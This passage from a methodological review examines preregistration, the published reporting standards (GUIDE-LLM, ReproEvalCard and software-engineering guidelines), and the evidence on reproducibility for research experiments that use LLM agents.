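Horton proposed "push button" reproducibility instead of registration, where anyone can copy the code, insert their own API key and rerun the experiment. A later version of his paper, co-authored with Filippas and Manning, acknowledges the risk of a specification search. It recommends publishing the code and repeating each experiment with many variations of the prompt.

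In one of its experiments, agents with different political views rated how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They rated larger increases as less fair in all four versions of the experiment. In the original version, liberal agents rated the increases 0.73 points lower than moderates did on a four-point scale. When the team translated the prompt into other languages and back into English, liberals rated them 0.12 points higher than moderates did. The effect of price was therefore more stable than the difference between liberals and moderates, which readers could not have seen if the team had registered only one prompt.

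Open code makes a result reproducible, but it leaves out whatever the team tried and abandoned. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility from credibility, which depends on whether the result reflects a robust phenomenon or a pipeline tuned to produce it. Outsiders could investigate credibility by running the alternatives, but reviewers have deadlines and API costs add up, so often nobody does, whereas the original team already knows what it tried. Vaccaro's argument shows that open code isn't enough, but it gives no reason to do without the code.

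### Room for unexpected findings

Some important findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration, which a fixed plan might discourage. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and can then register a follow-up to confirm anything surprising. This reply is especially convincing for experiments with agents, because a follow-up costs little. The pricing team might need only an afternoon to confirm a chance observation, while a psychologist might need a new grant.

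According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared psychology and neuroscience papers that followed a reviewed plan with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two groups as equally novel and creative, and the planned studies as more rigorous. These ratings can't account for discoveries that researchers missed because they stuck to a plan.

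Researchers can register a design without testing a null hypothesis. The pricing team's plan centers on an estimate and its interval, and Vaccaro notes that researchers can also register a prediction task and the measure of its accuracy.

### Evidence from psychology

Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and cites three psychology papers. Two support the claim at least in part, and one does not.

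*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found the largest difference. It compared standard papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 standard papers. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a similar pattern in parapsychology, where an early version of the format also produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles. But a journal that has accepted a study in advance can't reject it for a null result, so the gap reflects less selective publishing as well as any reduction in searching for significant results. Ordinary preregistration only addresses the searching.

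Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered publications, compared with 0.36 in others. Registered reports don't explain this gap, because only 16 of the 89 preregistered effects came from papers that called themselves registered reports, and those averaged 0.18, only slightly less than the 0.22 average for the rest. However, the comparison did not match studies by topic, so preregistration may have been more common in areas of psychology where effects are small.

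*Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 studies without preregistration on similar topics from the same year, leaving out registered reports. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. The average effect size was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175). Vaccaro is therefore wrong to cite this paper as evidence that preregistered studies have smaller effects and more null results.

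The paper doesn't refute the claim either. The 99% interval for the difference in effect size runs from −0.12 to 0.04, so a moderate reduction is still possible. The team also counted results differently in the two groups. In preregistered papers, it looked for the results that matched registered hypotheses. In the others, it counted nearly every result that wasn't a check or labelled as exploratory. This broader count could have hidden a real difference, because the team thinks it lowered the share of positive results in those papers.

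Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies had larger samples than studies that weren't preregistered (a median of 216 compared with 116) and were more likely to include a calculation of the sample size they needed (55% compared with 23%). Preregistration may not have caused these differences, since careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

A registered plan is also of little use if researchers depart from it without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its deviations, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none.

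Supporters of preregistration have also relied on a 2023 project by Protzko and colleagues, which reported a high replication rate for 16 new findings. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' views on preregistration, gives the rate as 86% and cites it as evidence that preregistration and similar practices work. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the project's paper in 2024, partly because the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although the paper said it had. The 86% should therefore no longer count as evidence for preregistration.

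The evidence from psychology is strongest for registered reports and mixed for ordinary preregistration. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to experiments with agents. Registration could help more than in psychology because there is more searching for favorable results to prevent, or it could help less because researchers can easily run an experiment before registering it.

### What conferences and journals could ask for

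Some researchers already preregister experiments with agents, as the coding study shows. But Vaccaro says the field developed largely without the safeguards that social scientists built after their replication crisis. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, and at a minimum to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors tried, and funders would consider requiring registration for grants.

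Registering the minimum is a sensible start, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't penalise exploratory work. A venue that rewards preregistration should also compare each paper with its plan, since psychology's preregistration badge didn't ensure that authors disclosed their deviations. This comparison is easier for experiments with agents than for those with people, because if the team has registered the model snapshot, the settings, the number of runs and a hash of each prompt, a short program can check them against the run logs.

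## The published reporting standards compared

Even when a team has registered its plan, its paper has to report what the team actually did. Several groups have published standards for such reports. These groups largely agree that a paper should identify the model, the prompts and the sampling settings. They differ more on the scaffold, the run logs and the versions that researchers tried and dropped, which matter more for an agent than for a single prompt and answer.

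### Who wrote the standards, and how

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items. It covers studies that use models as research tools and studies of the models' own behaviour. The team chose the items through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts judges proposals over several rounds. In the first round, 68 experts rated each candidate item on a five-point scale. The team kept the items with positive scores and revised them in response to comments. In the second round, 80 experts voted on each item, and the team included those that won more than two-thirds of the votes, a threshold it had preregistered. Eight topics that fell short became optional items in the online version.

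A vote like this favours items that matter to most studies. Transcripts and computing costs were both made optional. Someone who uses a model to translate a survey may have little use for a transcript, but it is the main evidence of what an agent did. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may have excluded items that matter only in some contexts. They also note that the panel overlapped with the author group and represented some parts of the world better than others.

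Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines for software engineering through discussion. The project began at a research meeting in Barcelona in 2024, and its members then met every two weeks. At least two of the 22 authors worked on each guideline, and every author had to read and endorse the complete text. Outside experts and journal reviewers also commented.

The guidelines distinguish seven types of study. Researchers may use a model to label data, to judge the quality of something, to synthesise findings or to stand in for human participants. They may also study how engineers use models, build new tools on top of models, or run benchmarks. Eight guidelines apply to these studies:

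- declare the use of a model and its role
- report the model's version, configuration and customisation
- report the design of the system and the prompts
- report session traces, which include run logs
- use suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics
- include an open model as a baseline
- have people validate the model's output
- report limitations and any steps taken to reduce them

Each guideline separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), and the division depends on the type of study. The guidelines require full interaction logs for studies of how engineers use models, unless the logs are confidential, but only recommend them for the other types. They require an open model only for benchmarks. Researchers who depart from a recommendation should briefly explain why.

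*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a ten-field form for evaluations of systems that work in several stages, including agents with tools. Pattnayak and Bhatia, both at Oracle, presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They first audited published papers and report that, for every field on the form, at least a quarter of those papers left out the information or gave only part of it.

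*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, by Gallifant and colleagues, is a standard for medicine that also came out of a Delphi process. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the research design and the task. Baltes and colleagues found it a poor fit for software engineering because it includes items about usability in clinical care but has little on tool architecture or benchmarks. It would be a poor fit for the pricing experiment for the same reason.

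### The audit behind ReproEvalCard

Pattnayak and Bhatia audited 55 papers, nearly all from 2022 to 2025, about systems that retrieve documents, use tools or chain several prompts together. They looked for eight kinds of information in each paper, its appendices and any linked repositories, and marked each as present, partial or missing. Doubtful cases counted as missing. They found that:

- 75% of papers had no randomness controls, such as a seed or a number of runs
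- 61% had no record of intermediate steps, such as tool calls and plans
- 37% didn't give the prompts or criteria for judging the output
- 34% described their tools incompletely
- 27% didn't describe the model that acted as judge

The average paper provided 3.2 of the eight items. Pattnayak and Bhatia also identified the most serious gap in each paper, which was most often missing prompt text (40% of papers).

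They then tried to reconstruct the set-up of 20 of these papers from the text and appendix alone, and reported success with two. Missing randomness controls blocked 80% of the attempts, while missing prompts and missing sampling settings each blocked 60%.

The two successes conflict with the study's own data. A reconstruction was supposed to count as a success only if the paper fully specified every component, but the detailed results list no paper that fully specified its model, sampling settings or prompts. By that rule, all 20 should have failed. The separate figures for agents also contain an error. The audit counts 15 papers about agents, but the published shares of 64%, 31% and 17% don't match any whole number of papers out of 15. The lack of randomness controls is probably real, because the two people who coded the 20 papers agreed on it in every case, but the exact percentages are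 less trustworthy.

The reconstruction test also excluded repositories, where Baltes and colleagues want researchers to publish their complete prompts, so a paper could meet all their requirements and still fail the test.

### What each standard requires

In this table, "required" means a core item in GUIDE-LLM, a "must" in the software engineering guidelines, or a field in ReproEvalCard. "Recommended" means an optional or encouraged item in GUIDE-LLM or a "should" in the software engineering guidelines.

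| Part of the record | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | ReproEvalCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Required, with date of access | Required, with date of the experiment | Required, but no date |
| Prompts | Required, with an exception for agents | Required in full | Required, as templates or instructions |
| Personas | Absent, though the text counts as part of the prompt | Required if models stand in for people | Absent, though the text counts as part of the prompt |
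| Sampling settings | Required, with number of runs | Required; default values recommended | Required, with seeds and number of runs |
| Scaffold | Required, as a description under "customization" | Required: architecture, agents' roles and a summary of the tools; full tool definitions recommended | Required: tool definitions and environment |
| Run logs | Recommended | Recommended; required for studies of how engineers use models | Required |
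| Analysis decisions | Required for cleaning and exclusions; absent for statistical tests | Required for metrics and for tests that compare models; absent for refusals | Required for metrics, scoring and aggregation; absent for refusals |
| Pilot history | Required for changes to prompts; recommended for other models tried | Recommended for prompts | Absent |
| Cost | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |

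Some of these "required" entries are not strictly mandatory. A summary page for GUIDE-LLM calls the core items the minimum required standard, but its instructions describe reporting all of them as "not a prescriptive requirement". Researchers can write "N/A" where an item doesn't fit. The requirements of Baltes and colleagues apply only to studies that intend to follow their guidelines. Pattnayak and Bhatia's worked example is a card with several fields marked as missing. A journal that adopted any of these standards would therefore have to decide which gaps to accept.

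The standards disagree most clearly about agents' prompts. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting every prompt word for word may be impractical for agents, and allow source code, configuration files or a structured description instead. Baltes and colleagues require every prompt and an explanation of how software generated any that changed during the run. They make an exception only for private or confidential material.

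The stricter rule is better for most experiments. Fish and colleagues' study of pricing agents has roughly 25,000 prompts, too many to print, but a scaffold can save them all to a file without extra work. Source code is an incomplete substitute because, when a prompt contains the agent's earlier notes or another agent's message, the code shows where that text goes but not what it was.

The standards also disagree about run logs. *GUIDE-LLM* has an optional item on transcripts, but it covers conversations that participants or researchers had directly with a model, so it barely applies to experiments in which agents interact only with tools or each other. In a separate core item, researchers state whether they shared their code, prompts or logs, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

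Baltes and colleagues go into much more detail. They recommend recording every tool call, with its arguments, result and place in the sequence. They also want researchers to report which of the available instruction files, skills and sub-agents the agent actually used. If the pricing team gave its agents a file of negotiation advice, for example, readers would need to know whether any agent had opened it. The guidelines recommend a log format compatible with OpenTelemetry, a general standard for software logs, rather than one invented for the study. ATIF, the format for agent logs that Harbor documents, was designed for the same purpose, so researchers still have to choose between existing formats.

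GUIDE-LLM also has a core item on whether people checked the model's output, which Baltes and colleagues only recommend and ReproEvalCard omits. It is the only one of the three with an item on funding and other ties to AI companies, including free access to models.

### What the standards miss about agents

GUIDE-LLM treats an agent as a customised model. "Agentic workflows" is one of eight boxes under "customization", alongside fine-tuning and web search. Researchers write a single description covering all the boxes they tick. The instructions mention multi-step reasoning and tool calls, but a team could tick the box and name only the software it used, so a reader still wouldn't know which tools the agents had or what they could see of one another's work.

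The software engineering guidelines would produce a much better description because they require researchers to report each agent's role, how the agents communicate, their reasoning framework and the tools available to them. They also recommend explaining what kind of task each sub-agent handles and how it returns control to the main agent.

None of the three standards explicitly mentions the rule for stopping a run or the policy for retrying a failed one. These rules matter because about 19% of the runs in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment ran out of time without an answer. The standards also omit the digest of the container image.

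There is a similar gap in the rules on reporting pilot work. GUIDE-LLM's rule on disclosing how researchers refined their prompts is strong but covers only prompts. A team that tried several tasks, outcome measures or scaffolds could complete every core item without mentioning the ones it abandoned. None of the three standards has an item on preregistration.

### A weak and a complete record of the pricing experiment

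The weak record below is about as detailed as a short methods section. The complete record describes the version of the experiment the team registered. All entries are invented.

| Part | Weak record | Complete record | Standards that would catch the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "GPT-5.4" | `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, direct API calls, 3 to 9 June 2026 | All three for the version; GUIDE-LLM and Baltes and colleagues for the dates |
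| Prompts | "Agents saw a figure of 1,000 or 200 and then set a price" | Every message for all 40 items, word for word, in a public repository | All three, unless the team uses GUIDE-LLM's exception for agents |
| Persona | "Agents acted as shop owners" | One persona in the "You are" format, with its full text; the team made it up, and it represents no population | All three for the text; none for the population |
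| Sampling settings | "Default settings" | Low reasoning effort; 2,000-token limit; temperature and top-p unset; 50 runs per figure for each item | All three |
| Scaffold | "A simple agent" | Code version; no tools; no memory between runs; a run ends at the first price or after five steps; two retries after a failed call, none after a refusal | Baltes and colleagues and ReproEvalCard for the tools; GUIDE-LLM for the memory; none for the stopping rule or retries |
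| Run logs | "Available on request" | All 4,000 logs in the repository, including failed runs | ReproEvalCard; the other two only recommend sharing them |
| Analysis | "We compared median prices" | Software reads the number after "Price:"; 212 agents declined and are excluded; the index is 0.30, or 0.28 if the prices they mentioned are kept; medians for each item, then the average across items | GUIDE-LLM for the exclusions; ReproEvalCard for the order of the steps |
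| Pilot history | Nothing | 12 wordings on two models, tested on five other items; indices from 0.05 to 0.55 | GUIDE-LLM for the wordings; none for the full history |
| Cost | Nothing | $40 for the 4,000 runs | None requires it; two recommend it |

A second team working from the weak record would have to guess nearly everything, though the record isn't dishonest and a reader could easily take it for an adequate summary.

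No single standard would have produced the complete record, so a team would have to combine several. GUIDE-LLM would have helped most with the excluded answers and the earlier wordings, and ReproEvalCard with the logs. Two other documents cover some of what remains. Batzner and colleagues' persona checklist covers whom a persona represents, and Vaccaro's preregistration template includes limits, retries and the pilot history.

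### Who follows the standards

Adoption is hard to measure, and there are few visible examples. The GUIDE-LLM website lists four studies with completed checklists, in a list marked as under construction. One examines gender bias in models' moral judgments, and the rest are about other subjects, such as funding for global health. All four have at least one author who also helped write GUIDE-LLM, so they show that researchers can complete the checklist, but not that people outside the project have adopted it.

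Some publishers' rules about AI may have little to do with experiments on agents. As Baltes and colleagues explain, ACM requires authors to disclose any generative AI tools they used to create content. This rule concerns authorship and doesn't require a team to identify the model snapshot or publish the prompts of the agents it studied.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report how their preregistered study of code review follows the software engineering guidelines, which makes it a more demanding test. They classify their five agents as a new tool built from models, and describe each agent's role, tools and control loop. They publish all the prompts and a transcript of every session. One of their three models has open weights, and they pinned it to an exact revision and recorded the versions of all 196 software packages it ran with. For the two commercial models, they could give only the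 provider's version, and they acknowledge that they couldn't verify whether the weights had stayed the same.

The study only partly meets two recommendations. The guidelines recommend repeating experiments, but the team repeated only 27 of the 465 code reviews, twice each, because of the cost and environmental impact. The team also didn't check whether the agents' comments were correct or their fixes were good. The omission is reasonable in a study of how many tokens agents use, and the team discloses it in the paper.

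Even these transcripts record only the size of each tool's result, not its content. For the agents that only read code, an outsider can recover the content by replaying the logged calls on the published version of the project. This doesn't fully work for the agent that changed the code, because the transcripts also leave out the text of its edits.

Some of the most useful parts of the paper, such as its account of three pilot studies, go beyond what the guidelines require. Two of the pilots failed. In the first, lower code quality was strongly associated with higher token use (correlation −0.68), but the high-quality examples were also much smaller. In the second, the association disappeared, but 12 of the 13 low-quality examples came from a single project. The team changed its sampling method because of these failures. Without this history, readers wouldn't know why the final sample limits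 the number of examples from each project, or that an earlier version had given a misleadingly strong result.

The paper also reports that, halfway through the experiment, the team found that some tools could return an almost unlimited amount of text, 11.3 million characters in one case, which inflated the token counts. The team stopped the experiment, fixed the tools, filed an amendment to its registration and repeated all 67 affected reviews. It later corrected the registration, which had wrongly stated that the agents had not yet run on the sample. A dated registration with amendments preserves a record of events like these, which a checklist completed at the end of a project could easily miss.

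### Burden, overlap and box-ticking

Researchers may reasonably object that this documentation takes too much time. The checklist for the software engineering guidelines has more than 55 items, although many apply only to particular kinds of study. GUIDE-LLM is much shorter, and researchers can answer an item by pointing to a section of their paper, but if they use several models for different purposes, they have to complete the relevant parts for each one.

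The objection is much stronger for some items than for others. Writing down a snapshot's name takes seconds, and a scaffold can save prompts, settings and token counts automatically. Repeating an experiment, running a second model or paying people to check the output can cost more than the original study. The code review team ran an open model alongside two commercial ones, but it repeated only a small share of its reviews, and nobody checked the agents' output. A journal could reasonably require the items that take little effort and ask authors to justify leaving out the expensive ones.

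Baltes and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to ask whether the authors made "reasonable efforts", and usually to treat missing details as a reason for minor revisions. The GUIDE-LLM instructions recommend completing the checklist during the research, because versions and settings are easy to overlook later. If the pricing team waited until its paper was under review, it might have to search old emails to find out which of its 12 wordings it had tested on which model.

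The complaint that standards overlap is more justified. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) makes 51 recommendations for literature reviews that use AI. Of these, 28 are general good practice, including full reporting of versions, prompts, settings and costs. *GUEST* includes them so that researchers can use the document on its own, "not because they are new". This helps someone who needs only one standard, but the pricing team could plausibly face GUIDE-LLM, ReproEvalCard, the persona checklist and Vaccaro's template, and would have to give the model's version in at least three of them.

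Different fields need different information, so a single checklist wouldn't solve this. Medical researchers have to think about clinical use, and software engineers about the code that an agent can change. TRIPOD-LLM offers a sensible compromise within medicine, with a common core and additional items for particular research designs and tasks. Standards for agents could work the same way. The core would cover the model, prompts, settings, scaffold, logs and exclusions, and separate modules would cover personas, benchmarks or groups of interacting agents. Until such standards exist, a team can keep one detailed record and copy from it into whichever forms a journal requests.

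Box-ticking is the hardest problem to fix by rewriting a checklist. GUIDE-LLM's item on sharing code has boxes for "yes", "no" and "N/A", plus space for a link. A team can truthfully tick "yes" even if the script doesn't run. Batzner and colleagues found this kind of gap in some repositories linked from persona papers. Baltes and colleagues see the same danger in limitations sections, which may list randomness, bias and contaminated training data without explaining how any of these affected the study. They advise reviewers to treat a formulaic section as a more serious flaw than the omission of any one limitation.

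Reporting items are harder to complete carelessly when they require answers that readers can check. A reader can compare `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` with the logs, but has to take "We reported the model version" on trust. Readers can also check the number of excluded runs, the hash of a prompt file or the digest of a container image. Baltes and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider whether a new team could use exactly the same prompts in exactly the same way. A reviewer of the pricing paper could test this in a few minutes by choosing one of the 40 items, assembling its prompt from the repository and comparing it with the text in the log.

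## Does documentation improve reproducibility?

Journals and conferences that require a reporting checklist assume that the extra work will make results easier to reproduce. That assumption combines four claims:

1. Authors leave out information that a second team needs.
2. Authors supply more of it when a journal or conference asks.
3. Other teams reproduce well-documented studies more often.
4. The documentation causes the higher success rate, rather than the general care of the authors who provide it.

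A reporting rule works as intended only if all four are true. Much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as machine learning and animal research, and doesn't always apply to experiments with agents.

### What authors leave out

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers describing experiments with LLMs and checked what each one reported. Seventy-eight came from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and seven from Automated Software Engineering (ASE), another leading conference in the field.

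| Information | Papers that gave it (of 85) |
|---|---|
| A specific model, rather than just "ChatGPT" or "LLM" | 77 |
| Prompts, or templates for them | 50 |
| Temperature | 29 |
| How the researchers dealt with the model's limit on the length of its input | 22 |
| Other sampling settings, such as top-p and top-k | 14 |

Another 35 papers came with no code or data, and 15 more came with too little for the team to fill the gaps. The audits of twelve benchmark papers and of 55 papers on multi-stage systems found similar omissions, so the claim that authors leave things out is well supported.

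Leaving a detail out of a paper doesn't always prevent a rerun. If the temperature is missing, for example, a second team may find it in the code or correctly guess that the authors used the default. Somebody has to try to repeat the experiments to find out how much the omissions matter.

### Eighteen packages and five reruns

Angermeir and colleagues limited their reproduction attempt to the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of these came with code and data that looked complete, and they got only five to run. The table lists the problems they found in the 18 packages, some of which had several.

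| Problem | Packages affected (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Missing files or scripts | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting versions of other software | 6 |
| General errors in the code | 5 |
| Model no longer available | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Outside service no longer available | 1 |

Of these problems, only model withdrawal is specific to commercial LLMs. The rest could affect any study that depends on software, and a container image would have prevented many of the version conflicts. A paper could therefore report its model, prompts and settings perfectly and still come with code that nobody can run.

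The team repeated each of the five working studies up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500. It then estimated the range that held the middle 95% of its own results and checked whether the published figure fell inside. It did not ask the original authors for help.

| Original study | Task | Published figures within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Translating programs into other programming languages | None of the averages tested |
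| Ahmed and colleagues | Summarising code | None |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Extracting structure from software logs | 25 of 32 |

No study reproduced in full. Angermeir and colleagues count the last two as partly reproduced and the other three as failures.

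The largest gap was in the translation study. Pan and colleagues had reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but the reruns ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%. For translations from Go, the published figure was 85.5% and the reruns ranged from 50.1% to 54.5%. Pan and colleagues had specified the model only as "GPT-4", so the second team had to choose a snapshot and picked `gpt-4-0613`. The second team also had to build the software that ran the translated programs, because the package didn't include it. The snapshot and the software could each have contributed to the gap.

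The failure to reproduce the code summary study affects its conclusion more. Ahmed and colleagues had proposed adding automatically extracted information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, their method still did slightly better than the simpler prompt for Java, but it did worse for Python and PHP. They too had not specified the exact model version.

A published figure can fall within the range of repeated results without being well confirmed. In the study of security flaws, the precision of one configuration (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied from 50% to 82% over 30 identical repetitions. The published figure of 75.2% lies in that range, but so do many values that would support a different conclusion.

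"Reproduced in full" is also a very strict standard for a study with many results. Even if nothing had changed since Xiao and colleagues ran their experiment, about one figure in 20 should fall outside a 95% range by chance. If the 32 figures were independent, the probability that all of them fell inside would be

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

Some of their seven misses were tiny, such as 0.857 when the lowest rerun value was 0.862. Chance can't explain the results for Siddiq and colleagues in the same way. It would put only one or two of their 26 figures outside the range, but 21 fell outside it.

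Five studies are too few to estimate how often such research can be reproduced. If the true rate of full reproduction among runnable studies were 45%, all five would fail to reproduce fully about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The finding that 64 of the 69 papers couldn't be rerun at all is much better supported, at least for these two conferences in 2024.

The reruns also can't show whether a pinned model stays the same, because the second team often had to use a different snapshot or guess the original one. The paper by Siddiq and colleagues named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their code didn't, and the second team ran `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. All five studies measured performance on tasks with a scoring rule, so a behavioural study such as the pricing experiment might reproduce better or worse.

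### What happens when journals ask

The best evidence on whether requests for documentation work comes from animal research. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a reporting checklist called ARRIVE at the journal *PLOS ONE*. They randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts either to normal handling or to a request for a completed checklist giving the page where each item was reported. The journal eventually accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained reviewers scored these without knowing which group each belonged to.

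No paper in either group reported everything on the checklist. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it. The only statistically significant improvement among the 38 items was in the share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. The share of papers that reported all four items most important for judging bias (randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals) was 1.5% without the request and 0.9% with it.

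The request may still have had a small general effect, since the checklist group reported 29 of the 38 items at least slightly more often. But the trial was large enough to detect a substantial improvement in most items and didn't detect one. The request also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, which may explain the weak result. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten *Nature* journals that made authors complete a different checklist when they first revised a paper. Reporting improved more at these journals than at comparison journals, but the papers were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the journals could have contributed.

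An animal researcher who never calculated a sample size can't honestly supply the calculation at submission. A team that experiments with agents can still fill in most of the gaps then if its scaffold saved the prompts, settings and logs. The trial may therefore understate what a request for documentation could achieve in agent research, but only if researchers receive the request before they start.

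The evidence from AI conferences is harder to interpret. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2019. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the same programme also included a code submission policy and a public reproducibility challenge. Any of the three could have caused any later improvement at NeurIPS.

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To see whether checklists had contributed, the team compared how fast the reporting of seven kinds of information was rising at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The pace increased in only 15 of the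 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Descriptions of hardware were the exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that included one rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it.

This method could miss a real effect. If a checklist raised reporting from 40% to 60% in its first year and reporting then stayed at 60%, the comparison would suggest that the checklist hadn't helped, because the trend after its introduction would be flat. Growth also has to slow as a practice becomes nearly universal, and 91% of papers already used open data in 2024. The study is better evidence that sharing began to increase before the checklists than that the checklists had no effect.

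*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) found some signs of improvement in 10,405 checklists from four language processing conferences. Authors seemed to report details such as summary statistics and hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training a model) more often than in earlier papers. But the later figures came from the authors' own answers, whereas researchers had checked the earlier papers by hand. Authors can overstate what their papers include. The paper cites figures from NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to include code, but reviewers put the share at 27.7%. A gap that large could make reporting appear to improve when it had not.

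More recent checklists also show signs of haste. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, another language processing conference. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were blank or no longer than ten words. Of 1,809 checklists, 281 contained at least one pair of contradictory answers (15.5%, although the abstract gives 6%). For example, some authors said they had not used or created any datasets or other artifacts, then answered "yes" to a question about documenting them. Word counts are a crude measure, since a short explanation can be sufficient. Questions about experiments had the fewest inadequate explanations, so the problem may be smaller for reproducibility than for ethics.

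Keita and Homan object that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could fill in any such form convincingly. Journals therefore have good reason to check the materials, but checking them once may not be enough either.

ACM gives its "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge to papers whose materials reviewers have examined and found complete, working and well documented. Angermeir and colleagues looked at the papers with this badge about a year after the conferences and found eight whose materials no longer met this standard. Four had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work, and one lacked adequate instructions. The paper describes these eight as half of 16 badged papers, but its breakdown lists only 15, with 11 from ICSE and four from ASE.

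The reviewers may have missed these faults, or the packages may have stopped working later. Most of the materials had apparently not changed since the conferences, but even unchanged code can break when other software changes or a provider withdraws a model. A badge would be more informative if it included a date and a list of the results the reviewer reran.

### Success rates with and without shared code

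In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed data or equipment they couldn't obtain and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others.

| What the original authors shared | Studies | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
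|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At least part of the study could be reproduced in 86% of cases with shared code and data, but in only 33% with shared data alone. This is the clearest comparison in favour of sharing, but the samples are small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%). A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

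The definition of success is also generous, because it covers only the experiments that the team completed. One study counted as a success although the team completed only 10% of its experiments. The team did not complete every experiment in any study that shared code, and in five of the ten failures without code it got no result at all, usually because time ran out. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much work a second team can do in 40 hours. Getting more done in that time is still a benefit, since few researchers will spend longer than a week on someone else's paper.

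Gundersen and colleagues' data can't support their further conclusion that once authors share their code, it hardly matters how well they document it. The team could find faults such as missing version numbers only in code it had, and six of its seven attempts to reproduce studies with shared code succeeded. Any such faults were therefore bound to appear mostly in successful attempts. The team did find that poor descriptions of data were associated with failure. Attempts failed for all five studies whose online dataset didn't match the one in the paper, and for all four in which the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing.

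In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tested whether a paper alone is enough by trying to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. An attempt counted as successful if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded. In ACM's terms, these were replications because Raff built the software independently.

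Raff was more likely to succeed in reproducing papers that specified their hyperparameters, which supports the value of documentation. Describing the hardware and releasing code made no detectable difference. Raff deliberately avoided reading released code, so the result for code doesn't conflict with the finding that shared code helps people who use it. The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff measured by how many times a paper needed rereading before the implementation was essentially complete. That measure is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings.

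The much larger study by Coakley and colleagues doesn't add independent evidence on this point. It estimates that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the team didn't rerun any papers. It applied the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues to the share of papers in each group. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and 27% had only open data:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

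The estimate must rise whenever sharing rises, because the calculation assumes that sharing is correlated with success. It also depends on rates from only 22 attempts, all on studies at least ten years old.

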